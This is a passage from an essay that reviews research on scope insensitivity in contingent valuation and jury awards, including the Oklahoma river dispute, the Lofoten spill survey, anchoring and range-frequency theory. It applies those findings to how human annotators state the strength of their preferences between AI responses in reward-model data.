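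### The dispute over an Oklahoma river

William Desvousges, who had led the bird study, returned to the question of adequacy in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012). He and his colleagues found only three studies that let a reader judge whether the response was large enough, and concluded that it was too small in all three. They also sorted the wider literature into passes, failures and mixed results. By Whitehead's count, a little over a third of the studies passed, compared with 29 of 35 in the two older lists combined.

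Some of that difference may come from how they classified studies. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, says that one of his papers counted as mixed because it reported which statistical models showed a response and which didn't. Another counted as a pass, but he had cut it down to a single model that passed after a journal referee called a similar analysis "nonsense". A tally like this can penalise researchers for reporting more of their results. His account also suggests that some papers counted as clear passes had reported more mixed results before review.

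One of the three studies was a 2009 survey by David Chapman and colleagues for the State of Oklahoma, which was suing Tyson Foods over damage to the Illinois River and Tenkiller Lake. The survey passed the ordinary scope test, but Desvousges and colleagues argued that the difference was too small for declining value or substitution to explain. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) answered that the critics had misread the survey's scenarios and that the adequacy criteria could not be applied to the study. *More contingent valuation debates* (2016), a post on an economics blog, quotes the critics' rejoinder that if the value of the clean-up depended on how its benefits changed over time, as Chapman and colleagues now argued, the survey should have told people about those changes but did not.

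Meanwhile, the critics Desvousges, Mathews and Train had run their own adding-up test, reported in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (2015). They adapted the Oklahoma survey and divided the clean-up into four successive parts. Separate groups valued the whole and each part, with any earlier parts described as already in place. The average value was $201 for the whole, and the averages for the four parts added up to $610. That total is about three times the value of the whole, and it would have been four times if people had been completely insensitive to scope.

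Whitehead objected to both the design and the data. The survey hadn't told people what they had already paid for the earlier parts, so he thought the parts should add up to more than the whole and that only a one-sided test was appropriate. Desvousges and colleagues had simulated the effect of those earlier payments and found it too small to matter. *Reply to Whitehead* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train 2020) also points out that his version of the test can't detect scope insensitivity. If people offer $60 for each part and $60 for the whole, the parts add up to more than the whole, which Whitehead would count as a pass.

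Whitehead's criticism of the data is stronger. The survey asked people whether they would pay a stated cost, and fewer people should say yes as the cost rises. But 61% agreed to pay $45 for the whole clean-up and 69% agreed to pay $80. Only 172 people valued the whole clean-up, and they came from an inexpensive online panel that anyone could join. The critics replied that such problems are typical of the method, and found the same kind of reversal in 12 of 15 data sets from Whitehead's own papers. His later work supports them on this point, since Whitehead, Haab and colleagues found reversals in 22% of comparisons between cost levels across 120 data sets (*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, 2025).

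Whitehead also re-estimated the values in three other ways, and the data passed the adding-up test in two of them. One of the two allowed some people to place a negative value on a cleaner river. The other added up medians, although the median of a total isn't generally the total of the medians. Desvousges and colleagues rejected both and listed 12 mistakes altogether. In 2024 Whitehead conceded one mistake, treating two estimates as equal because their confidence intervals overlapped. He then recalculated the interval for the whole as $234 to $2,062, which contains his $1,114 estimate for the sum of the parts, and concluded that the data still didn't fail the test.

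This is weak evidence that the values add up. Whitehead's best estimate for the whole was $434, and the parts together were worth about two and a half times as much. The interval is so wide that the survey couldn't have detected even a large failure, and treating a non-significant difference as a pass repeats the mistake the panel members warned about in 1994. The test points to a serious failure to add up, but the sample is too small and too erratic to measure it well. The original Oklahoma survey, which used in-person interviews and a large random sample, put the value of the whole between $245 and $328. An adding-up test with data of that quality would be much more informative.

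### Who paid for the research

All the main participants in this exchange had worked for a party to a pollution case. Chapman and colleagues worked for Oklahoma, and Whitehead worked for Florida on its claim against BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Whitehead says that BP paid for the 2015 adding-up test and that the critics' 2012 review grew out of a different damage case. The critics' 2020 reply nonetheless declares no competing interests.

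The adding-up test reappeared in a book edited by McFadden and Train (2017), *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*. Whitehead says in *They doth protest too much, methinks* that BP funded every chapter except McFadden's own. Edward Leamer, who had sat on the NOAA panel, co-wrote two chapters. The book closes with a legal analysis advising officials who seek compensation for environmental damage to abandon contingent valuation. Whitehead's *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2024) compares the project to Exxon's in the early 1990s and complains that it looks for faults without trying to fix them, which may be fair but doesn't make the faults less real.

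### Oil spills in Arctic Norway

Lopes and Kipperberg analysed a 2013 web survey that asked 1,400 Norwegians whether they would pay a yearly tax to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. Each person considered one of four spills, which would soil between 5 and 400 kilometres of coast, with larger spills doing more harm to birds, seals and seafood. The average household would pay 1,086 kroner to prevent the small spill, 1,418 for the medium one, 1,639 for the large one and 1,869 for the very large one.

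The difference between the smallest and largest spills was significant (p = 0.002), but the differences across all four sizes, tested together, were not (p = 0.14). The second result may be due to small samples, since the two middle groups had only 200 people each before exclusions.

Doubt about the scenario explained part of the weak response. Respondents read that a spill was certain within ten years unless the government acted, but they didn't believe it, especially for the largest spills. On average they gave the small spill a 54% chance and the very large one a 27% chance. Someone who thinks a disaster is half as likely reasonably offers less to prevent it. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for these beliefs, the payments ran from 1,020 to 2,394 kroner, and the elasticity they report rose from 0.27 to 0.41.

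They also tested the warm-glow explanation by controlling for people who said they were giving what they would normally give to charity, or that they would pay for any good environmental cause. The elasticity rose to 0.38, but the scope tests became no more significant. Adjusting for income, past visits to the islands and experience of oil spills made little difference to the response. The statistical method mattered more than most of these adjustments. A method that assumed less about the distribution of answers gave 1,141 kroner for the smallest spill and 1,327 for the largest, and cut the elasticity from 0.27 to 0.08.

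Lopes and Kipperberg had also removed about a quarter of respondents, mostly people who rejected the question or gave reasons that had nothing to do with the value of the coast. Putting them back weakened the response to scope. There are good arguments for excluding such people, but they are also the people one would expect to ignore scope, so removing them makes the public look more responsive than it is.

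### Thresholds

In the BP-funded book, James Burrows and three colleagues reviewed the scope tests for environmental goods. They graded each study as a pass, a failure or mixed, and suggested elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response. Whitehead objects that nothing justifies either number. He also doubts some of the grades, since the abstract of one supposed failure reports a pass. Dugstad and colleagues also call the 0.2 threshold ad hoc. Lopes and Kipperberg consider 0.2 adequate, partly because other studies have found similar figures, but those findings show only that such figures are common.

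A threshold also means little unless everyone uses the same formula. Lopes and Kipperberg divide each change by the average of the starting and final values. With this formula, no increase can exceed 200%, and the eightyfold rise from 5 to 400 kilometres counts as 195%. This makes weak responses look stronger when the amounts are far apart. For the same payments, the logarithmic formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.27, and 0.19 instead of 0.41 after the adjustment for people's beliefs, so the Norwegian survey passes the 0.2 threshold only with Lopes and Kipperberg's formula.

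Some studies use models that can't show a weak response to scope. In a choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in cost and in features such as the area of forest protected, and researchers infer the value of each feature. Dugstad and colleagues point out that the usual model assigns the same value to every additional unit. If that value is above zero, the elasticity has to be 1, whatever people actually think about larger amounts. Four of the ten environmental studies they examined used only this kind of model. In their own experiment on renewable energy in Norway, more flexible models gave elasticities from 0.13 to 0.58.

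Desvousges and colleagues argue that elasticity only changes the question from whether the response is large enough to whether the elasticity is. They are right that elasticity can't determine what counts as enough, but it does let readers compare a study of birds with one of forests, and see how much anyone defending a weak response has to explain.

### When a weak response is reasonable

The usual defence is that additional units are worth less than the first ones. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of giant panda habitat in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. If the pandas need roughly 200 hectares, it is sensible to pay almost nothing for more. Additional units can also be close substitutes for the first, like the household's second park.

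We can check this defence by calculating how steeply the value per unit would have to fall. The last column of the table shows the average value of a unit in the smaller amount divided by the average value of an added unit.

| Comparison | Increase in amount | Stated value | Scope elasticity | Fall in value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, mall survey | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 | 990 times |
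| Wilderness areas | about 10 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 | 5 times |
| Norwegian coast | 80 times | 1,086 to 1,869 kroner | 0.12 | 110 times |
| Norwegian coast, adjusted for beliefs | 80 times | 1,020 to 2,394 kroner | 0.19 | 59 times |

A fivefold fall is easy to accept for wilderness, because someone may care most about having some protected land and less about each additional area. The Norwegian figures are harder to judge. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that people see Lofoten as exceptional, so any serious spill would spoil it, and the length of soiled coast would matter less. This is believable for a famous landscape, but the same data could also mean that people paid little attention to the damage described.

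The bird figures are very hard to defend in this way. People would have to value each of the first 2,000 birds at four cents, and each of the next 198,000 at about a thousandth of that. Even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so saving that many wouldn't have made the species safe and further rescues unimportant. A tight budget can't easily explain the result either, since people offered $80 for the smallest programme and some could presumably have afforded more than another $8. Confusion over the percentages in the questionnaire might explain it, but then the answers still don't measure the value of the birds.

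These defences apply less readily to annotators. Economists vary a physical amount, such as a number of birds, and value can reasonably rise more slowly than the amount. The quality gap between two AI responses is already a difference in value, so stated strength should be proportional to it. If correcting the tenth error in an answer matters less than correcting the first, the gap should reflect that. An elasticity well below 1 is reasonable only if the researcher measures the gap by something like the number of errors corrected. Annotators also see both responses, so they have no reason to doubt that the better one exists.

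A three-grade scale coded 1 to 3 also limits the elasticity. It can't exceed ln(3) / ln(100), or 0.24, across a hundredfold range of quality gaps.

### The opposed verdicts

In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a set of articles on contingent valuation. Jerry Hausman, Diamond's co-author on the wilderness study, said in his title that the method had gone from "dubious to hopeless", and cited scope insensitivity among his reasons. Carson called it in his title "a practical alternative when prices aren't available". Whitehead complained that Hausman had largely ignored the research since 1994. Hausman's verdict is too sweeping for results like those from the wilderness areas, where people offered much more for much more land. But Carson's case for the method's usefulness doesn't show that a court or a government can use an ordinary survey to measure how much more a larger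 good is worth.

Some defenders have since moved away from the NOAA panel's preferred design, a single yes-or-no vote on a stated cost. Whitehead stopped using it in 2017 and now asks each person several such questions, because one vote provides so little information. Whitehead and colleagues also reran 52 comparisons from 16 studies, each between separate groups, and found that the estimation method affected whether a difference was significant. Asking several questions should give more precise estimates, but it revives the panel's worry that people will adjust their later answers to be consistent with their earlier ones.

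Outside opinion is also still divided. *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), a post on the same economics blog, sides with Desvousges and colleagues on the adding-up test and calls contingent valuation "far from perfect" and vulnerable to scope problems. It treats their 2020 reply as final and doesn't discuss Whitehead's 2024 response. Lopes and Kipperberg, by contrast, conclude that failing a statistical scope test doesn't by itself invalidate a study, and advise researchers to report the size of the response and investigate why it is weak.

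## Why stated strength does not follow the size of a difference

Lopes and Kipperberg collected 13 explanations for why people respond weakly to scope. Most concern economic theory or survey design, including substitutes, small samples and vague descriptions. Many of these have no obvious counterpart when someone compares two AI responses. Psychologists have offered other explanations that could apply to anyone who has to report how much something matters. They tested people's responses to birds, refugees and court cases, so applying their findings to annotators is a prediction.

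An annotator who reports a strength of preference forms a sense of how much the difference matters and then turns that sense into a grade, a rating or a sum of money. If g stands for forming the sense and h for turning it into an answer, the response function is

s = f(d) = h(g(d))

Distortions in g and h compound. Suppose a gap 100 times as large feels only 10 times as important, and something 10 times as important gets a number only about 3 times as high. Stated strength then rises only about threefold. Here g and h each have an elasticity of 0.5, so the overall scope elasticity is their product, 0.25. A developer can change h by changing the answer format, but this can't recover differences the annotator didn't feel.

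The best evidence for splitting the process this way is an experiment described in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999). In it, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum evaluated public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Each visitor used one of four measures: willingness to pay, political support, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The 37 problems ranked in much the same order on all four measures, with rank correlations from 0.76 to 0.87, about as high as the measures' reliability allowed. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that one underlying feeling about each problem largely determines all four answers. If so, errors in g will show up in every format, and the agreement between sliders and subscription prices in PRISM-X is less reassuring than it looks.

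### Judging by a typical example

Kahneman and colleagues explain the result of the Atlanta bird study by what people picture. Someone who reads about birds dying in ponds of waste oil probably imagines a single oil-covered bird, and the sum they name expresses how they feel about it. The picture is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000, so the number has little effect unless something draws attention to it. Kahneman and colleagues use the term "extension neglect" for judging a set by a typical member and neglecting its size.

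The same pattern appears when no money is involved. People who have watched an unpleasant film or held a hand in cold water judge the whole episode by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can even make people rate the episode as less bad, although the total pain is greater. Household budgets and a badly written survey are therefore less plausible explanations for the bird result.

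People do use the size of a set when it is prominent and they can easily tell whether it is high or low, but they tend to add its effect to that of other features when they should multiply the two. In an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Ritov, people read that the population of a species in a coastal preserve had fallen by a certain percentage, and decided how much of a $40 contribution to divert to restoring it. They gave more when the species was appealing and when the decline was larger, but a larger decline raised the contribution by almost the same amount whether or not they liked the species. If each dolphin matters more than each member of a less popular species, a larger decline should raise the contribution more for dolphins than for the other species.

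For annotators, this account predicts a flattened f when the gap depends on how many errors a response contains. An annotator who added instead of multiplying would raise the grade by the same amount when the count rose from one error to five, whether the errors were misspellings or wrong drug doses. One vivid error might also determine the grade for a whole response. Kahneman and colleagues suspect something similar in the study of DDT and PCBs off Southern California. The larger programme covered the bald eagle, the peregrine falcon and two obscure fish, while the smaller one covered only the fish. People may have valued each list by its most appealing member, in which case the study passed its scope test because the larger programme included the eagle and the falcon, not because it covered more species.

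Many economists would blame the survey instead. Lopes and Kipperberg describe "symbolic bias", where people treat a small amount of damage as a symbol of a larger problem, and "metric bias", where they value a good on a cruder scale than the researcher intended. They also cite a review of many studies, which found that people responded more to scope when surveys described changes in absolute numbers. If the survey is at fault, better descriptions would help, but Kahneman and colleagues call insensitivity "inevitable" and think it naive to expect small changes in method to overcome it.

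Their own examples suggest that calling complete insensitivity "inevitable" is too strong, though the word may be fair for weak sensitivity. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, people offered $3.78 to reduce one risk of death and $15.23 to reduce a risk about 600 times as large. In a British study, people would pay 29% more to prevent three times as many road injuries. Both results give a scope elasticity a little above 0.2, which means the amounts rose with the size of the benefit, but far less than in proportion.

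### Feeling and calculation

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing something by feeling from valuing it by calculation. When people rely on feeling, the value they assign jumps as the amount goes from zero to some, then stays almost level as the amount grows, whereas people who rely on calculation respond more steadily to the amount.

If annotators work the same way, the shape of f will depend on how the two responses differ. One insult in a response might be enough for annotators to rate the other "much better", and three more insults would hardly change the rating. When two pieces of code differ in how many tests they pass, annotators would probably count the tests, and f would be closer to a straight line. A developer who pooled ratings from both kinds of prompt would then overrate small offences relative to small bugs.

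*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* goes further and argues that feelings are an ordinal system, better at ranking things than at measuring them, which helps explain why valuations based on feeling respond so little to scope. If so, an annotator who relied on feeling could choose the better response in nearly every pair and still have little idea how much better it was.

The evidence on emotion is mixed, however. *The generality of the emotion effect on magnitude sensitivity* (Gong and Baron, 2011) reports three experiments. Stronger emotion went with greater sensitivity to amount when people said what they would pay to save species, to prevent health problems or to prevent bad outcomes in news stories. Emotion went with less sensitivity only in the experiment on compensation for losses. Perhaps people who care about a problem also give more attention to its size. Developers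 shouldn't assume that grades on emotional prompts will change the least with the size of a difference.

### Numbers of lives

In many experiments on the senses, the felt strength of a stimulus, ψ, is a power function of its physical strength, φ:

ψ = kφ^β

The exponent β is the scope elasticity. At β = 0.5, a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) argues that people respond to deaths in a similar way, and calls this psychophysical numbing. It cites earlier experiments on wars that found an exponent of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. When the same casualties were presented as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost proportional. Such a large effect from changing the units suggests that the flattening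 isn't a fixed limit on what people can feel.

In the first of three studies by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 54 students imagined that they were government officials choosing between aid programmes. Two programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a road or employment programme, rather than comparing the two directly. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees, the average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one.

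In the second study, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

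In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. Most of them required more lives to be saved when the disease was deadlier. Among those who did, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. The students then ranked three treatments after seeing how many deaths each would prevent. Most now favoured the treatment that saved the most lives, and only about 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of victims saved.

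Fear of riots or disease could justify a preference for the small camp, but it does not seem to explain the students' answers. A little water might start a riot in a huge, desperate crowd, and disease might spread faster there. Only one student in the first study mentioned riots, though, and seven mentioned contagion, some of them as a reason to help the large camp. In the second study, the gap between camps was no wider where water was scarcest, which is where one would expect riots.

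Replications are a bigger problem for the theory. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in total. The second study replicated both times, but the first gave the opposite result in all three attempts, with people preferring to save the same number of lives in the larger camp. This may be because the second study's questionnaire stated what percentage of the camp's need the plane would meet, whereas people in the first had to work out proportions themselves. Slovic, one of the original researchers, still argues in *Valuing life* (2024) that people value a life highly when it is the only one at risk and much less when it is one of many.

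Annotators may therefore see correcting one serious error as a large improvement in a response that contains only that error, but a small one in a response with twenty. The strength they state would then depend on the share of errors corrected, which should not matter if the correction does equal good in both cases. Ziano and colleagues' results suggest that annotators are most likely to do this when the instructions or layout draw attention to proportions.

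A British Academy article describes a model that offers another reason for weak sensitivity to large numbers. In this model, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most events kill few people, so a rise from 5 deaths to 50 passes many familiar tolls, while a rise from 50,000 to 500,000 passes hardly any. The model predicts that people in countries used to mass deaths will react differently from people elsewhere. On this account, an annotator's f would depend on the gaps they had met before and might change with experience.

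### What people can judge without a comparison

A quantity that matters can still have no effect on a judgement if people can't tell whether it is high or low. Hsee (1996) showed this with two second-hand music dictionaries. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them would pay an average of $24 for A or $20 for B. People who saw both would pay an average of $19 for A and $27 for B. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have until they see another one. Psychologists use the term "evaluability" for how easily people can judge an attribute on its own.

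The effect can make people prefer a smaller option to a larger one. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged one dinner set at a time rated 24 intact pieces above a larger set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. A 2025 conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, reports a replication with 403 people. The preference for the smaller option appeared in every study the team repeated, although in one it was less than half its original size. The replication gave weaker support for the obvious result, that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

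Weaver and Garcia explain such reversals differently in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*. They propose that people average the parts of a thing when they see it alone and add them up when they compare it with another. For example, adding a job at a local credit union to a résumé that lists Goldman Sachs lowers the average but raises the total. On this view, people who see the larger dinner set alone know that the extra plates are worth something, but they average the value of the pieces instead of adding it up.

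The two explanations predict different results for a long AI response that makes one excellent point and several mildly useful ones. If Weaver and Garcia are right, the extra points should lower its score when an annotator rates it alone and help it when the annotator compares it with a shorter response. The two methods could then give different results about length even with careful annotators. Evaluability predicts such a difference only where the annotator can't judge the extra material without a comparison.

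Knowing a subject can let people judge size without a comparison. Lopes and Kipperberg cite research suggesting that people who use an environmental good are more sensitive to its size than people who don't. Similarly, a pharmacist can tell that a dose is ten times too high without seeing another response. So f is probably steeper for annotators working within their own expertise.

### Two responses together, one pair at a time

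Annotators usually see both responses in a pair, which should help them choose the better one. But the strength of their preference is a judgement about the whole pair, and they see each pair on its own. In this way they are like people in an external scope test. They do grade many pairs in a row, but seeing two limericks is little help in judging how much two medical answers differ.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that when people judge something alone, they compare it with other things of its kind. People call an eagle big and a compact car small, though the car is larger. To test this, the researchers asked 114 people to set punitive damages for a child badly hurt because of a faulty safety cap, for a business fraud, or for both. People who saw one case gave a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. People who saw both gave a median of $2.5 million for the injury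 and $0.5 million for the fraud, and 75% of them awarded more for the injury. The fraud evidently seemed serious when people judged it as a fraud, but much less so when they compared it with a child's injury.

The participants also read that the court had awarded $500,000 in compensation for the injury and $10 million for the fraud, and these sums may have influenced the people who had nothing else to guide them. But a second experiment, on damage to coral reefs and a cancer of the elderly, found a similar effect without such sums. People who rated one problem before hearing of the other gave the reefs an average importance of 3.78 out of 6 and the cancer 3.24. For the problem they rated second, with both in mind, the averages were 3.62 for the reefs and 4.26 for the cancer.

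For annotators, this would make f vary with the kind of prompt. A better limerick and a better answer about a drug dose might both earn a "much better", for example. More careful annotation wouldn't remove the problem, because the annotator has judged each pair correctly.

Seeing the two responses together can also distort the grade in the opposite direction. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side but then experience only one. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes*, summarise Hsee and Zhang's finding that people who compared options that differed in quantity overestimated how much happier the better one would make them. A chatbot user normally gets one response, and may never notice a difference in length or polish that looks obvious to an annotator. This would raise f for small gaps and,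 combined with a limit at the top of the scale, compress it from both sides. But some differences that users miss are still important, such as a wrong drug dose, which is more dangerous when the user can't tell it is wrong.

### Scales with ends

A three-grade scale limits how strong a preference people can state, and some people shorten it further by saving the top grade for a larger difference. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) found in *Assessing Punitive Damages* that people who saw one court case on its own tended to place it towards the middle of any bounded scale, whichever case it was. They considered this a modest source of error.

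A simple model shows what it would do to f. Let m be the middle of the scale, s₀ the grade that a person would give without any pull towards the middle, and c a number between 0 and 1:

s = m + c(s₀ − m)

On a scale from 1 to 3 with c = 0.5, a true grade of 1 becomes 1.5 and a true grade of 3 becomes 2.5. The higher grade was three times the lower one and is now only about 1.7 times as high. If every annotator had the same c, a developer could recover the true grades by rescaling, but nothing can distinguish two gaps that both received the top grade.

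The other items an annotator grades also affect the result. In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to explain how people sort things into categories such as "small" and "large". In his account, people partly judge where an item lies between the smallest and largest they have seen, and partly try to use each category about equally often. The judgement J is a weighted average,

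J = wR + (1 − w)F

where R is the item's position in the range, (item − smallest) / (largest − smallest), and F is the proportion of the other items that are smaller. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and experiments often put it near 0.5.

Suppose two annotators follow this formula exactly, with w = 0.5, and each grades five pairs from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). The grade before rounding is 1 + 2J.

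| First annotator: quality gap | Grade before rounding | Second annotator: quality gap | Grade before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 20 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 60 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 80 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 100 | 3.00 |

The first annotator sees mostly small gaps and spreads them across the scale, so a gap of 4 gets a grade that rounds to 2, "better". The second annotator sees mostly large gaps, so a gap of 20 gets a grade that rounds to 1, "slightly better". Both annotators rank their own five pairs correctly, but pooling their grades would train a reward model to treat the gap of 4 as larger than the gap of 20. The first annotator also gives a gap of 100 a grade only 1.7 times as high as the grade for the gap of 4, though the gap is 25 times as large.

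Range-frequency theory therefore predicts that f will be flatter than it should be and will depend on the mix of pairs an annotator happens to receive, which is irrelevant. The dependence matters most when different groups of annotators work on different material, as they did for HelpSteer3. If everyone graded a random sample from the same pool, f would still be distorted, but in roughly the same way for everyone.

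Psychologists disagree about whether the other items change how large something feels or only which word people choose for it. If only the word changes, developers could avoid the problem by asking for answers in dollars, because "$5" means the same for limericks as for medicine. Kahneman and colleagues think their jury experiment shows that the feeling changes, since the awards reversed on a dollar scale. That inference isn't secure, because they also argue that the number of dollars people attach to a feeling is largely arbitrary. If it is, a comparison could change the number without changing the feeling.

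### Anchors

People who have just considered a number, called an anchor, tend to give answers close to it, even when it is irrelevant. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people wrote down the last four digits of their social security number and said whether the local directory listed more or fewer doctors than that. Their estimates of the number of doctors were then strongly correlated with those digits.

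Anchors affect valuations much as they affect estimates. In another experiment, visitors to the San Francisco museum estimated the height of the tallest redwood in California and said how much they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. Before giving each figure, they said whether it was above or below a number the researchers had chosen.

| Question | Low anchor | Average answer | High anchor | Average answer |
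|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the tallest redwood | 180 feet | 282 feet | 1,200 feet | 844 feet |
| Payment to save 50,000 seabirds | $5 | $20.30 | $400 | $143.12 |

The average answer moved by 55% of the distance between the anchors for the tree question and 31% for the bird question. The payment rose sevenfold even though the number of birds was always 50,000. A hundredfold change in the number of birds had a far smaller effect in Atlanta.

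*Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) reports a comparable effect on a question where people might have firmer views. Burone and Leitner asked 1,494 people in Spain how much of their spending they would give up for perfect health. The first amount on offer was 12.5%, 25% or 50% of their spending, and its estimated effect on the figure people later named was between 29% and 43%. Highly educated people were less influenced by a high first amount. Burone and Leitner also cite a study of insecticide-treated mosquito nets that found no such effect.

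Survey respondents could be reasonable to let a number influence their answers, because it may be a hint about what a programme costs or how tall a tree is. That can't explain the experiment with social security numbers, but it might explain part of the effect when an annotator sees an example amount of money in the instructions. The developer gets the same result whether or not the annotator's response to the number is reasonable.

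An anchor shared by all annotators would shift and flatten f. Suppose the instructions use $10 as an example, and each answer is 70% the annotator's own figure and 30% the anchor. Someone who would have said $1 then says $3.70, and someone who would have said $100 says $73, so the ratio between their answers falls from 100 to about 20. If the anchor is instead the annotator's previous answer, the order of the pairs will affect the data, and most of the resulting error will look like noise. Even on a slider with hidden numbers, like PRISM's, the starting position could act as an anchor. The $10 limit on subscription prices in PRISM-X could also have been an anchor.

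### Why dollar answers vary so much

Sums of money have no upper limit, so they avoid the problem of a top grade, but they have a different weakness, which appears most clearly in research on juries. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) studied punitive damages, the money that a court orders a defendant to pay as a punishment on top of compensation. Its 899 participants, all eligible for jury service, each read 10 of 28 cases in which a company's product had injured someone. Some participants rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and some rated how severely the court should punish it, both on seven-point scales. The rest named an amount in dollars.

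Large groups agreed closely about which cases were worse. The ranking of the 28 cases by median award had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking by average punishment rating. Sunstein and colleagues add that men and women, rich and poor people, and people of different races would probably rank the cases similarly. But the awards of individuals and of simulated 12-person juries were erratic.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade show how erratic the answers are by calculating how much of the variation in them came from differences between the cases. The rest came from differences between people and from noise.

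| Measure | Original answers | Answers converted to each person's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Dollars | 6% | 51% |

Differences between the cases explained only 6% of the variation in the raw dollar amounts. Taking the logarithm of each amount raised that share to 42%, and ranking each person's amounts instead made them nearly as informative about the cases as the punishment ratings. So people did have consistent views about the cases, but these were hard to see in the raw dollar amounts.

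The explanation comes from experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of sounds. If the experimenter says that one particular sound is a 10, different people give similar numbers to the other sounds. Otherwise, each person picks their own starting point, called a modulus, and some use numbers many times larger than others do, though presumably they don't hear the sounds as louder. Jurors naming dollar amounts also have to pick their own starting point, because nobody tells them what any standard case is worth.

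Two jurors can agree that one case is ten times as bad as another and still award very different sums. If the first awards $10,000 for the milder case and $100,000 for the worse one, while the second awards $1 million and $10 million, the first juror's award for the worse case is a tenth of the second juror's award for the milder one. Taking logarithms turns the hundredfold difference between the jurors into a constant that a researcher can subtract, and ranking each juror's awards removes it completely.

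Kahneman and colleagues looked for evidence that people who name larger sums care more. Average awards did not correlate significantly with demographic characteristics or with the importance people attached to features of the cases, such as malice. In environmental surveys, the amounts people say they would pay usually correlate weakly or not at all with factors such as income. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has the data to separate the arbitrary part of these differences from the meaningful part.

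Dollar amounts can also reflect considerations that ratings leave out. Jurors awarded much larger sums against large companies than against small ones, but company size did not affect their ratings of outrage or punishment. Larger awards against large companies make sense as fines, since a payment that ruins a small firm may not matter to a large one. An annotator might similarly name a larger sum because they imagine a wealthy user, even though the difference between the responses is the same. Ratings can also miss consequences altogether if they measure the wrong thing. Jurors' outrage was no greater when the injury was severe than when it was mild, and an annotator who rates how careless a mistake was may likewise ignore how much harm it could do.

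Exxon paid for this research too, although Sunstein and colleagues say that the company is not responsible for their conclusions. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues analyzed real jury awards and concluded that critics had exaggerated how unpredictable punitive damages are, because the characteristics of a case predict the logarithm of the award fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues accept the finding but reply that defendants and plaintiffs live "in a world of dollars, not of log dollars", where a small error in the logarithm can mean a large amount of money.

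If annotators choose their own moduli, each person's answers will follow f multiplied by a personal constant. Pooling those answers would add a great deal of noise and give the most influence to whoever names the largest sums. Bounded scales reduce this problem but don't remove it, because one person may use "much better" often and another hardly ever. Junge and Reisenzein (2013) warn that rating scales contain considerable random error, which is most serious for researchers studying individuals rather than averages. When a preference dataset has only one judgement for each pair, there are no repeated judgements of that pair to average.

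A developer who takes logarithms to remove these personal constants must convert the figures back before training. Otherwise, an improvement valued at $100 would count only twice as much as one valued at $10, because the base-10 logarithms of 100 and 10 are 2 and 1.

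## What annotation data show about strength and quality

If annotators respond to size as people did in the bird and refugee studies, their stated strengths will rise too slowly with the quality gap. To test this, a researcher has to measure the gap without asking the annotator. They could plant a known number of errors in a good response, have experts count the errors in unaltered model responses, or use tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems where one response passes nine of ten tests and another passes two. The researcher would then ask other people how much better one response is and check whether their answers rise with the measured gap.

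Nobody seems to have published such a test of stated strength of preference. In the nearest studies, radiologists counted planted errors, or annotators judged the same responses in two formats or on two occasions. Most of these are about whether judgements are reliable, but a reliable judgement can still be insensitive to size.

### Noise, inconsistency and insensitivity

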